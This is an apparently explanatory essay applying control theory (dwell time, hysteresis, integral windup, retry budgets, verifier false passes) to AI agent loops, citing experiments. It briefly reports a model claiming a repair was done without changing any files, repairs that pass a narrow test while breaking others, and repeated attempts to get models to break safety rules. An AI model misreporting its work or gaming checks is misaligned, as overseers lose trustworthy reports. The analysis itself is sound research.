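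After one stay of length T and one switch, V is at most v × e^(−gT) times its earlier value. This factor is below 1 only if T is longer than ln(v)/g. Delay makes V shrink more slowly, by an amount b for each unit of delay, so the full condition is:

average dwell time > ln(v) / (g − b × delay)

If v = 2 and g = 0.5, the average dwell time must exceed 1.39 time units when there is no delay. A delay penalty (b × delay) of 0.3 raises the minimum to 3.47, and a penalty of 0.4 raises it to 6.93. Once the penalty reaches 0.5, the condition can't guarantee stability for any dwell time. A slower loop therefore needs to switch less often, although stale results may cause it to switch more often.

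Other changes use up the same margin. An agent may adjust its settings, revise its goals or rearrange its workflow while it runs, and Eslami and Yu combine all of these in a stability budget:

g > cost of adjusting settings + cost of revising goals + b × delay + ln(v₁)/T₁ + ln(v₂)/T₂

Here T₁ is the average time between controller switches, T₂ is the average time between workflow changes, and v₁ and v₂ are the largest jumps that each type of change can cause. An orchestrator could exceed the budget by changing its plan, team and goal within an hour, even if each change would be safe on its own. If separate agents control the terms, none of them can check the total alone, so they need a shared budget or a supervisor.

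Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but a system that violates it may still be stable. Eslami and Yu tested it only in small simulations with two state variables and no language model. They predicted that one system would be stable at dwell times above 1.30 seconds. They report the observed boundary as about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 in a figure caption. A boundary of 1.2 seconds fits the theory, but 1.35 would mean that the system was unstable at some dwell times where the theorem guarantees stability.

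The close match could also be a coincidence. They took g from the equations of the slower mode but left out its delayed feedback, which still acts when the delay is zero. Including that feedback lowers the slowest decay rate from 0.61 to about 0.10, which would raise the predicted minimum severalfold.

The test of the whole budget compares two extreme cases. The stable case was 0.217 under budget and the unstable one was 4.662 over. In the unstable case, adjusting the settings alone used 2.8, more than four times the budget of 0.609. The comparison therefore can't show whether the amounts used add up as the formula assumes.

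### Can hysteresis guarantee a dwell time?

Eslami and Yu prove that it can, as long as there is a limit on how fast the score comparing the two plans can change. Suppose the score is positive when plan A looks better and negative when plan B does. The controller switches to A when the score reaches +h and to B when it falls to −h, so the score must change by 2h between switches. If it can't change faster than M per time unit, switches are at least 2h/M time units apart. With M = 1, a margin h of 1.74 guarantees the 3.47 time units in the example above.

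It is reasonable to assume a limit on how fast a temperature can change, but hard to justify the same assumption for a language model's ratings. If a model rates both plans from 1 to 10, the difference between the ratings can jump from +9 to −9 in one round. Even the widest usable margin, h = 9, then guarantees only that the system keeps a plan for one round. Hysteresis may still prevent many switches caused by noise, but guaranteeing a longer stay requires a stricter rule, such as a counter in the harness that forbids switching for a set number of rounds.

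The theory also assumes that every option would reduce the error if left alone, which a counter can't guarantee. A repair plan based on a wrong diagnosis has no positive g, so staying with it longer only uses more resources. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the quantities in their conditions may be hard to verify when language models make the decisions.

### Do language models thrash?

The best token-level evidence comes from *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, July 2026). The researchers gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, which is much rarer than the others in public code collections. They ran every intermediate solution through the tests, used another model to label what the agent had done between versions, and reviewed the labels by hand. One label, "revert", means that the agent went back to a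 solution it had already tried.

Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, used 12% of its output tokens on reverts when working in OCaml. The share was 5% in Python, 3% in Rust and 1% in Java. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used less than 1% in every language.

In OCaml, Gemma made 1,196 revisions that left the same tests failing, and 31% of them were reverts. It often rewrote identical code and moved between two or three broken versions. On one problem it made 14 unsuccessful revisions, alternating between two earlier attempts for the last seven turns. It then identified and fixed the OCaml error, and the solution passed. Gemma went directly from such a stuck state to a full pass 53 times in OCaml, and 60% of those passes came from a focused repair with a named cause.

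Gemma kept the same algorithm throughout that problem and changed only how it tried to code it, so this only looks like plan thrash. Noisy scores don't explain the repeated changes either, since 92% of its failed OCaml versions didn't compile, and a compiler normally rejects the same code every time. Gemma needed a better diagnosis of the error, and a dwell time would have kept it on a version that couldn't work.

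The label "rewrite", which marks where a model drops one approach and tries a new algorithm, is closer to describing a change of plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 11% of its tokens in OCaml on rewrites and still solved 95% of the problems. Many of those changes were probably worthwhile, so the share of tokens spent on rewrites doesn't measure thrash. To measure it, researchers would need to record how often an agent abandons a workable plan, returns to it and abandons it again.

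Gemma also revised solutions that were already correct. In one Python run, it had a solution that passed every test, but replaced it because it might be too slow, and the new version failed every test. It recovered, but then made the code worse again and submitted a broken version. A harness could prevent this by stopping at the first full pass, but it would have to run the tests itself, because Gemma often didn't. In 44 runs, Gemma reached a correct solution without ever getting a passing test result for it, and in 43 of those it never ran the supplied test script.

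These were short problems with all the tests visible, and the stronger models often solved them at the first attempt, so they had few chances to switch. Longer jobs might produce more switching back and forth. GPT-4's answer flipping, described earlier, doesn't show whether they do, because it involved an old model answering reasoning questions, not plans lasting many rounds.

### Is slow switching the bigger danger?

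Damping can worsen the opposite failure, in which an agent stays with a bad plan for too long. A long dwell time would keep the agent on that plan even if it noticed its mistake. In about two-fifths of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the agent stayed with a wrong diagnosis or an unsuccessful approach. This is a share of failed runs, so it can't be compared directly with the share of tokens that Wu and colleagues measured. Still, the evidence that coding agents stay with bad plans for too long is better than the evidence that they switch too often between good ones.

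A fixed dwell time for every kind of evidence is therefore a poor default. If plan B scores only slightly higher than plan A, the orchestrator can wait for several rounds of agreement before switching. But if plan A depends on a component that doesn't exist, waiting gains nothing, and the harness should allow an immediate switch. The Kubernetes autoscaler similarly adds copies at once but waits five minutes before removing them. An orchestrator could switch immediately when the evidence against the current plan comes from a check that gives the same result every time, and wait when it is another opinion.

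## What is integral windup, and does anything in an AI loop wind up?

Integral windup is the build-up of a controller's running total of past errors while the controller's commanded output exceeds what the system can deliver. This total keeps the controller correcting after the original problem has gone. An agent that stays with a bad plan for too long can look similar from outside, but its behavior is windup only if a running total of past errors causes it.

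Controllers keep such a total because reacting to the present error alone often isn't enough. Suppose a heater supplies 0.5 kilowatts for every degree that a house is below 20 °C, a rule called proportional action. If the house loses heat at 2 kilowatts, the heater matches that loss only when the house is 4 °C too cold, so the temperature settles at about 16 °C. Integral action adds a second response based on the sum of past errors. While the house is too cold, the sum grows and the heat increases with it. Åström and Murray (2020) prove in *Feedback Systems* that if such a loop settles, its error must be zero, because any remaining error would keep changing the sum. At 20 °C, the present error is zero, so all 2 kilowatts come from the response to the sum.

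This no longer works when the heater reaches its limit. Suppose the heater can deliver at most 10 kilowatts, and in every round the controller adds the latest error to the sum and then calculates:

command = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × summed error

Someone leaves the doors open on a freezing night, and the house stays 10 °C too cold for 30 rounds. The command reaches 10 kilowatts in round 5, when the sum is 50. This is the heater's full power, so a larger command has no effect, but the controller still adds 10 to the sum every round. By round 30 the sum is 300 and the command is 35 kilowatts.

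Now suppose the doors close and the house becomes 5 °C too warm, so the error is −5. Each round takes only 5 off the sum, and the command doesn't drop below the cap until the sum is below 125, so the heater runs at full power for 35 more rounds. A real house would get even warmer during those rounds, which would shrink the sum sooner but make the overshoot larger. The sum can shrink only while the house is too warm, so this controller has to overshoot to reduce it.

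Åström and Murray simulate a car's cruise control with the same two gains. At 5 seconds, the car meets a hill so steep that the throttle saturates. The car is back at its target speed by 25 seconds, but the throttle stays fully open, and the car goes well over the target before settling at 40 seconds.

### How engineers prevent windup

Conditional integration stops adding errors to the sum once the command has reached the cap, so the sum stays at 50. When the error turns to −5, the command drops to 2.5 at once. Another version adds up errors only when they are small. Åström and Murray use this version to illustrate the difficulties of adding such rules without careful analysis. For example, if proportional action can't bring a large error into the permitted range, the sum never starts to grow and the loop stays stuck.

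Back-calculation keeps summing but drains the total whenever the system can't meet the request. If I is the integral part of the command (0.1 × summed error), the update for each round is:

next I = I + 0.1 × error + (delivered − requested) / T

Below the cap, the heater delivers what the controller requests, so the last term is zero. Above the cap, the term is negative and pulls I down, at a rate set by the tracking time, T. A common rule of thumb sets T to the proportional gain divided by the integral gain, which is five rounds here. The request then levels off near 15 instead of climbing to 35, and falls to about 6 as soon as the error changes sign. With T = 1, it levels off at 11 and falls to 2.

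The best tracking time depends on the system. In *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) simulated systems recovering from a temporary disturbance and found that the best time was always shorter than the rule of thumb. When saturation was slight, correcting the stored error immediately worked best. But Åström and Murray warn that if the stored error drains too fast, measurement noise can cause an unwanted reset.

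The incremental form avoids a separate sum by calculating only how much to change the command:

change = 0.5 × (error − previous error) + 0.1 × error

The controller adds this change to the last command the heater actually delivered, which never exceeds 10. When the error goes from 10 to −5, the change is −8, so the new command is 2. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on building these controllers, notes that this form makes windup protection easy.

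A reset replaces the stored value when circumstances change. The chapter describes controllers that match their stored value to a person's setting during manual operation, so that the output doesn't jump when automatic control resumes. Resetting to zero is cruder because it also discards useful information. In the house that needs a steady 2 kilowatts, a controller that reset its stored value to zero would let the temperature fall again.

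### Which AI loops have something to wind up?

Saturation causes windup only if something stores the unmet demand. The test-suite loop's rule of one agent per three failing tests stores nothing between rounds, so it can't wind up. With 60 failures it requests 20 agents and gets eight, but when only six tests fail it requests two.

The loop also ends when every test passes, so stored error can cause trouble only if the loop continues after the main obstacle is gone (for example, when a repair cuts the failures from 12 to 2) or if the error carries over into the next job. Four parts of an AI system could store error.

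| Candidate | What accumulates | What saturates | What persists after recovery | What drains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry backlog | Waiting requests | The service that handles them | Old requests, some of them now pointless | Spare capacity, or deleting outdated requests |
| Effort or model-tier counter | Number of failures | The strongest model or largest team available | An expensive setting | A limit on the count, or a reset after success |
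| Failed attempts in context | Failed actions and error messages | The context window, which limits storage, not action | Records of mistakes already corrected | Trimming, rewriting or a fresh context |
| Lessons in memory | Conclusions about past failures | Usually nothing | Wrong or outdated advice | Checking and deleting |

### Retry backlogs

A queue is the closest match to an integrator. Åström and Murray model a web server's queue as growing at the arrival rate minus the service rate. The queue therefore adds up past differences between these two rates, as the controller's sum adds up past errors.

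Suppose eight agents each request one test run an hour without waiting for earlier results, and the test server handles ten runs an hour. If the server goes down for five hours, 40 requests pile up. After the repair, the backlog shrinks by only two requests an hour because eight new ones keep arriving, so it takes another 20 hours to clear. During that time every new result is late, and the delay also lowers the highest gain at which the loop is stable.

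Many of those 40 requests are for code that the agents have since replaced. If the server keeps only the newest request from each agent, no more than eight can wait, and the backlog clears in four hours. This works like conditional integration, since the total stops growing when further requests serve no purpose. Discarding customer orders this way would be a mistake because, unlike the excess sum in a controller's memory, each order is work that somebody still wants done.

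### Effort and model-tier counters

Suppose a harness adds one to a counter after each failure and subtracts one after each success. It uses a cheap model at counts of 0 and 1, a better one at 2 and 3, and the best and most expensive one from 4 upwards. Twenty failures in a row bring the count from 0 to 20, although there is no stronger model to switch to after the fourth. Once someone fixes the fault, the harness needs 17 successes before it stops using the most expensive model. Capping the counter at 4 would reduce that to one success.

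This example is invented, but real harnesses do keep counters of this general kind, with low limits that leave little to unwind. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that adds recovery advice to the context after an error. After three failed recoveries from the same error, it accepts the failure and lets the agent move on or ask the user. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a rule that allows three attempts in total when certain operations fail, with waits of one and two seconds between them. Faults that lasted one or two calls all cleared within the limit. In 101 other episodes, both automatic retries failed, and the agent then decided how to continue.

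Limiting one counter may not protect a system with several layers. IEEE's *Windup* explains that when an outer loop sets the target for an inner one, the outer loop can keep raising that target after the inner loop has saturated. Suppose a scheduling program assigns more repairs to the test-suite orchestrator every hour because progress is slow, although all eight agents are busy. The orchestrator can cap its own requests at eight, but the scheduler will keep assigning more repairs unless it receives a signal that the orchestrator is at its limit.

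### Failed attempts kept in the context

Most harnesses add each failed action and its error message to the history that the model reads on its next call. The longer history takes more compute to process and may also make the next attempt worse.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes make further ones more likely. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them each turn to add one word's number to a running total. They scored each turn against the model's own previous total, so one slip didn't automatically make every later answer wrong. Then they rewrote the histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers.

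The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect after an error-free history of the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Limiting the history to the most recent turns helped, though this suits a task where only the latest total matters. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering weren't affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use models that reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in them.

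Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three sets of agent tasks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled this effect. That is weak evidence, because they searched for descriptions such as repeated mistakes and inefficient plans, which can have other causes. The controlled experiment is more convincing, but it found positive feedback, in which errors produce more errors. This isn't windup, because nothing had to saturate first.

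*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) examines how the damage happens in six small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With a failed command and its error message in their context, the models repeated the command word for word in 19% of cases when choosing their most likely output, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so the main cause was the text of the command. Telling the models not to repeat the command didn't help. Replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

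The results are less clear for larger models repairing real software. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to repair bugs in Python programs. They retried each one from the original files, with and without a record of the failure. Retries succeeded in 71 cases with the transcript of the failed attempt and in 54 without any record. The difference wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, but it doesn't support the idea that failed attempts always make the next one worse.

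Some of the apparent gain may also be misleading. Ye and colleagues scored the repairs on the tests that had revealed each bug, then checked the successful ones against the full test suites. Repairs from retries that had seen earlier test results more often failed other tests that the correct repair passes. They made this check after seeing the main results, so the finding needs confirmation.

*FC-SWE* (2026) found the opposite effect in ordinary models. On problems that the first attempt had failed to solve, the base model solved 11.6% when it saw evidence of the failure and 13.7% when it tried again without it. After standard reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, the figures were 15.7% and 18.6%. Only a model trained to recover from failed attempts did better with the evidence, solving 19.0% compared with 17.0%. Its rate fell to 15.7% when it saw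 the failed code change without the verifier's findings. This fits Gumaan's result, since the failed action alone did harm and the diagnosis helped, but the differences are only two or three percentage points.

### Starting each round with a fresh context

A harness can remove failed attempts from the context by starting each round in a new session that receives the task and the current files, but not the earlier conversation. Gumaan describes this as the standard remedy and cites a statistical model by Yang, also from 2026, in which the error rate is about seven times as high when the context still contains the failed attempt.

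In Gumaan's own tests, however, deleting the failed attempt from the context made exact repetition 2.6 times as common and didn't change the success rate. If a model always picks its most likely output, the same context produces the same failed command. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but not by including the failed action. Random sampling, which most agents use, makes a clean retry more useful. Ye and colleagues used it for their plain retries, which repaired 30% of the earlier failures without any memory of them.

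A fresh context also doesn't clear anything outside the conversation. Ye and colleagues restored the original files before every retry, but a loop that clears only the conversation leaves half-finished edits and incorrect notes in place. The next session may treat them as correct. Restoring the files would remove the bad edits, but also any correct repairs.

Discarding old attempts can also slow progress. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found this in agents that repeatedly try to improve their best solution so far. It compared three ways of handling past attempts by measuring how often, after the first tenth of each run, a new attempt beat all earlier ones.

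| Treatment of past attempts | Attempts that set a new best |
|---|---|
| Keep about six recent attempts in full and discard the rest | 10.2% |
| Merge all older attempts into one short summary | 9.7% |
| "Folding", which keeps more attempts in a compact form | 12.0% |

Folding used about 12,100 tokens of context, compared with 18,400 when the harness kept recent attempts in full. The agents did best with a shorter context that covered more of their history. For a replanning loop, a sensible middle course would be to start a fresh session with the verifier's findings and a brief list of the approaches already tried.

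### Lessons written to memory

Some harnesses ask the model to write down what it learned from a failure, then show the note to later sessions, so a mistake in a note can last much longer than one in a transcript. If an agent writes "the test server is unreliable, skip the full suite" during an outage, new agents may still be skipping the tests a week after the server is repaired. This persistence is also what makes windup harmful, but here a single wrong note can cause it without any buildup.

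The model may also have little basis for its lesson. In one of Ye and colleagues' cases, the model reported on its first attempt that the job was done, but it hadn't changed any files. It then wrote a lesson that gave a faulty check in a particular function as the root cause, while adding that it couldn't confirm the details without seeing the source code. Overall, retries succeeded 67 times with a lesson and 71 times with the transcript, a gap small enough to be chance. Writing the lesson also required an extra call to the model.

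Ye and colleagues cite experiments by Dixit and others in which agents stored confident but wrong interpretations of a task and kept acting on them. In runs that stalled in a simulated household, the agents never mentioned the object they needed in their notes. When ordinary code extracted the failure signals instead, the object appeared in 86% of the notes.

Lessons can still help when a verifier supplies the evidence. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether guidance based on past verification failures helped GPT-5.6 Luna with tasks that required proofs about programs. The verifier accepted 42 more of the 372 attempts with the guidance than without it, a gain of 11.3 percentage points. One forbidden shortcut appeared in 28 attempts without the guidance and in none with it.

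*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) reports a gain of 19 percentage points in one comparison when an agent used notes it had written for itself about database tasks, but also a modest fall in overall accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the agent relied too heavily on notes based on only 12 runs. A harness could limit this risk by storing the evidence with each note and repeating the check before using the note again. In the test server example, one successful test run would be enough to delete the note.

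### Where the analogy fails

An integrator stores a single number, in which an error of +10 and a later error of −10 cancel out. But if an agent fails and then succeeds, both events stay in the transcript, and their order and wording can affect what the model does next. We could calculate that the heater would leave its cap once the sum fell below 125, but a transcript has no comparable threshold.

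Past errors may even help an agent recover from later ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had already recovered from one error without outside help. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, though some types of error may be easier to recover from every time.

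An integrator also always pushes harder while an error lasts, whereas a model may give up. Some of Ye and colleagues' retries ended without editing any Python file. This was less common when the agent had a record of the earlier failure, so the record seems to have helped keep it working. But when they told the larger GPT-5.4 only that its last attempt had failed, its success rate was 7.1 percentage points lower than with a plain retry, a difference that could be chance. Agents in failed runs don't usually give up early, since only 18% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied ended soon after the error became unrecoverable.

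A direct test for windup would be to block an agent for five, ten or twenty rounds, for example by switching off its test server, and then remove the obstacle. If the agent took longer to return to its normal spending and plans after a longer blockage, something in the loop would have wound up. Sinha and colleagues did not run this test, since they changed the history without blocking the agent. Nor did Ye and colleagues, who gave every retry the same unsolved bug.

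## What does it cost to retry until a check passes?

A loop can run up a large bill without storing any error. Suppose every attempt starts from the same files and a blank history, and succeeds with probability p. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a loop that retries until it succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.2, that is five attempts, and ten attempts are enough 89% of the time. For a set of tasks, coverage is the share that at least one attempt solves.

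The average success rate across many tasks is a poor predictor of how many attempts they will take. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5 on 90% of tasks and p = 0.001 on the other 10%. The average success rate is 45%, which would imply about 2.2 attempts per task. The true average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8 attempts, and the harder tasks account for 98% of them. Stopping every task after ten attempts would cut the average to 2.8 and still solve 90% of the tasks. If one task is impossible, the average is infinite without a limit on attempts.

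Each failure also makes it more likely that the task is hard. Before the first attempt, the expected number of attempts is 102. After five failures in a row, the chance that the task is hard is 78%. After ten, it is 99%, and the expected number of further attempts is about 990.

A loop that retries until it succeeds makes the most attempts on the tasks it is least likely to solve. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows why this divides a fixed budget badly. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, adding one more to the k already assigned raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p)ᵏ. This gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, a tenth adds 3.9 percentage points at p = 0.1, but only 0.1 points at p = 0.5 or p = 0.001.

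At least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey use rules that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. The best of these rules achieved at least half of the possible gain over equal attempts per task when the model mostly solved the tasks, but at most 13% when it mostly failed them. That was true even when the rule used the true success rates, which a budget planner rarely knows. With a perfect verifier and results from a related model's earlier runs on the same tasks, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%. Without those earlier runs, no method beat taking turns among the unsolved tasks. Most of these tests used small, older models, so the gains may differ for current ones.

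### Fresh attempts and one growing history

Twenty fresh attempts that each read 10,000 tokens use 200,000 input tokens. If the agent instead resends its whole history on each attempt, and that history starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 5,000 with each failure, the total is 1.15 million.

A growing history adds the most input tokens on hard tasks, where each attempt's probability of success, p, is low. With the same token counts, retrying until success uses an average of 10,000/p input tokens if each attempt starts fresh, and 10,000/p + 5,000(1 − p)/p² if the history grows, assuming that the history doesn't change p.

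| Success chance per attempt | Average attempts | Fresh attempts | Growing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200,000 tokens | 2.1 million tokens |

The last figure is well above 1.15 million, although both involve 20 attempts. Some runs last much longer than average, and because the history keeps growing, those runs add far more to the total than the short ones save.

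Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but attempts with a growing history still cost more than fresh ones. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20 attempts with a growing history cost as much as about 210,000 full-price tokens. The fresh attempts also repeat most of their text, so their cost falls to the equivalent of as little as 29,000 full-price tokens.

A growing history can still be worth its cost if it makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In this example, it would have to raise the success rate from 20% to 37% to break even without discounts. A starting rate of 30% would have to rise to 47%, well above the 39% that retries with a transcript reached in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

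### How coverage grows with more attempts

Interest in mass retrying grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Retrying could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

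Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a power law, which we can write as

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b depend on the model and the tasks. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if b = 1, four times as many if b = 0.5, and about ten times as many if b = 0.3.

This is puzzling, because the chance of failing on any single task shrinks much faster, by the same factor with every attempt. At p = 0.2, about ten more attempts cut the chance of failure from 10% to 1%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this fast decline on individual problems and traced the power law to the mix of difficulties. The easy tasks are solved early, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard. If p is spread evenly between 0 and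 1 across tasks, for example, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so 10% of the tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent b depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero. A set with more nearly impossible tasks has a smaller b and slower improvement. They also explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception in experiments that repeatedly tried to get models to break their safety rules. It eventually complied with every request, so there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the improvement, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

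Newer work puts more emphasis on measuring the hard tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends concentrating test attempts on them, since knowing whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75% barely helps predict coverage after thousands of attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how an average can mislead. Llama-3-8B succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

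### What retries cost on real software repairs

*FC-SWE* provides recent measurements for coding agents. It tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults. After a failure, the harness restored the original files and started a new session, which received the failed code change and the verifier's findings. The figures below are for the model before any extra training. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

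| Attempts allowed | Average attempts used | Tokens per task | Problems solved | Tokens per additional problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.36 million | 27.9% | 8 million |
| 2 | 1.72 | 4.06 million | 36.3% | 20 million |
| 5 | 3.45 | 8.22 million | 50.7% | 29 million |
| 10 | 5.68 | 13.57 million | 60.5% | 54 million |

The model solved half of the problems within five attempts and 60% within ten. If every problem had a 27.9% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have solved 81% within five attempts and 96% within ten.

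Each attempt used about 2.4 million tokens, no matter how many came before it, because the harness limited how much evidence it passed from one attempt to the next. Within an attempt, the model reprocessed its growing history at each of up to 100 steps, so it could process 2.4 million tokens despite a context window of about 65,000.

These token counts are approximate. *FC-SWE* recorded input tokens but estimated output tokens from character counts, and three logs for this model were missing. The runs also didn't reuse earlier processing of repeated text, so a commercial bill could be quite different.

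Raising the success rate saved more tokens than adding attempts. After training to recover from failures, the same model solved 60.7% of the problems with four attempts and 5.08 million tokens per task, not counting the compute used for training. With 11 attempts, it solved 70.7%. This can't be compared directly with DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 56% after 250 attempts, because the problems were different and the newer model saw feedback from its failures.

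In these runs, the benchmark's own tests determined both when the harness stopped and the final score, so a wrong repair that passed them would count as a success.

### When the check accepts wrong answers

A false pass occurs when a verifier accepts a wrong answer. In one *FC-SWE* case, a model fixed a crash by moving a single line of code. Its change passed the test for the crash but broke 30 other tests. A verifier that ran only the test for the crash would have accepted it.

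Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted answers that are correct:

share correct = p / (p + f(1 − p))

If f is 5%, an accepted answer is correct 83% of the time at p = 0.2 but only 17% of the time at p = 0.01. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More retries make it more likely that the loop accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. This is what happens at p = 0.01:

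| Attempts allowed | Accepts a correct answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| 20 | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

False passes can also make a loop look efficient. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, a verifier with a 5% false-pass rate would cut the average from 101.8 attempts to 3.7. The loop would accept an answer to each hard task after about 20 attempts instead of 1,000, but 98% of those answers would be wrong.

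Across that whole mix, 94% of answers accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 16% of those accepted on the tenth. Accuracy falls because most of the easy tasks have left the loop by then, while the model and the verifier stay the same. For most of the remaining tasks, a pass is more likely to be the verifier's mistake than a correct answer. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also found, when people rechecked accepted answers to maths problems, that answers were wrong more often if the problem had needed more attempts. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated how often the accepted answers were wrong.

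*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines false passes in short programming tasks. The researchers accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked them against a much larger set of tests. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong.

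They also calculated how many attempts were worthwhile if a correct program earned one point and a wrong one lost points. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though attempts were free. With that penalty, accepting a program that passes the check gains points on average only if more than 80% of passing programs are correct. If the verifier passes 5% of wrong programs, p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, must be above about 17%.

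The best limit on attempts depended on the model and on how much harm a wrong program would do. When wrong programs would do little harm, the Code Llama models could use many more attempts, because their share of false passes rose slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used older models and tests written by people, so the exact limits may not apply to current agents that write their own tests.

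The false-pass rate also depends on the model. On the same kind of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and found it was higher for weaker models. Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, even though the ones it makes are harder to catch. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, then at Iyengar's rates 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

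### How much a better verifier helps

A passing answer is reliable only if the false-pass rate is well below the success rate. At a 1% success rate, cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% raises the share of passing answers that are correct from 17% to 50%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises the share to 91%. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, eliminates false passes, provided that the problem is stated correctly.

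If the loop can try again, rejecting correct answers usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones. When 20% of answers are correct and the verifier passes 5% of wrong ones, also rejecting a fifth of correct answers lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 83% to 80%. In Bae's simulations on hard tasks, rejecting a fifth of correct answers barely reduced the benefit of directing attempts to more promising tasks, while passing 5% of wrong answers almost eliminated it.

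False rejections matter more when there is no second attempt. Iyengar found that a language model checking software repairs lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one repair to check, because it rejected correct repairs. A verifier can also reject every correct answer to a particular task, in which case the loop either accepts a wrong answer or retries forever. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 programming problems, and the tests rejected at least one correct solution for 35 of them.

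Adding a second check helps most if the two checks make different mistakes. If two checks each accept 5% of wrong answers independently, requiring an answer to pass both cuts the false-pass rate to 0.25%. At p = 0.01, the share of accepted answers that are correct then rises from 17% to 80%. If both checks accept the same wrong answers, the second one adds nothing.

Language models used as judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar studied eight on a set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the judges. Taking a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The second increase was proportionally larger, so the vote made an accepted answer slightly less likely to be correct. The judges' disagreements were more useful on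 a set of difficult science questions, where the vote increased the share of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidate answers per question.

Repeatedly running a flaky test creates a similar problem. If a test randomly passes broken code 5% of the time, running it 20 times on the same code gives a 64% chance of at least one pass. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code.

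### When attempts aren't independent

The coverage formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If an agent repeats a failed command word for word, as Gumaan's models sometimes did, it uses another attempt without getting a new chance to succeed. A reliable test that rejected a wrong answer once will reject it again, so exact repetition doesn't add false passes.

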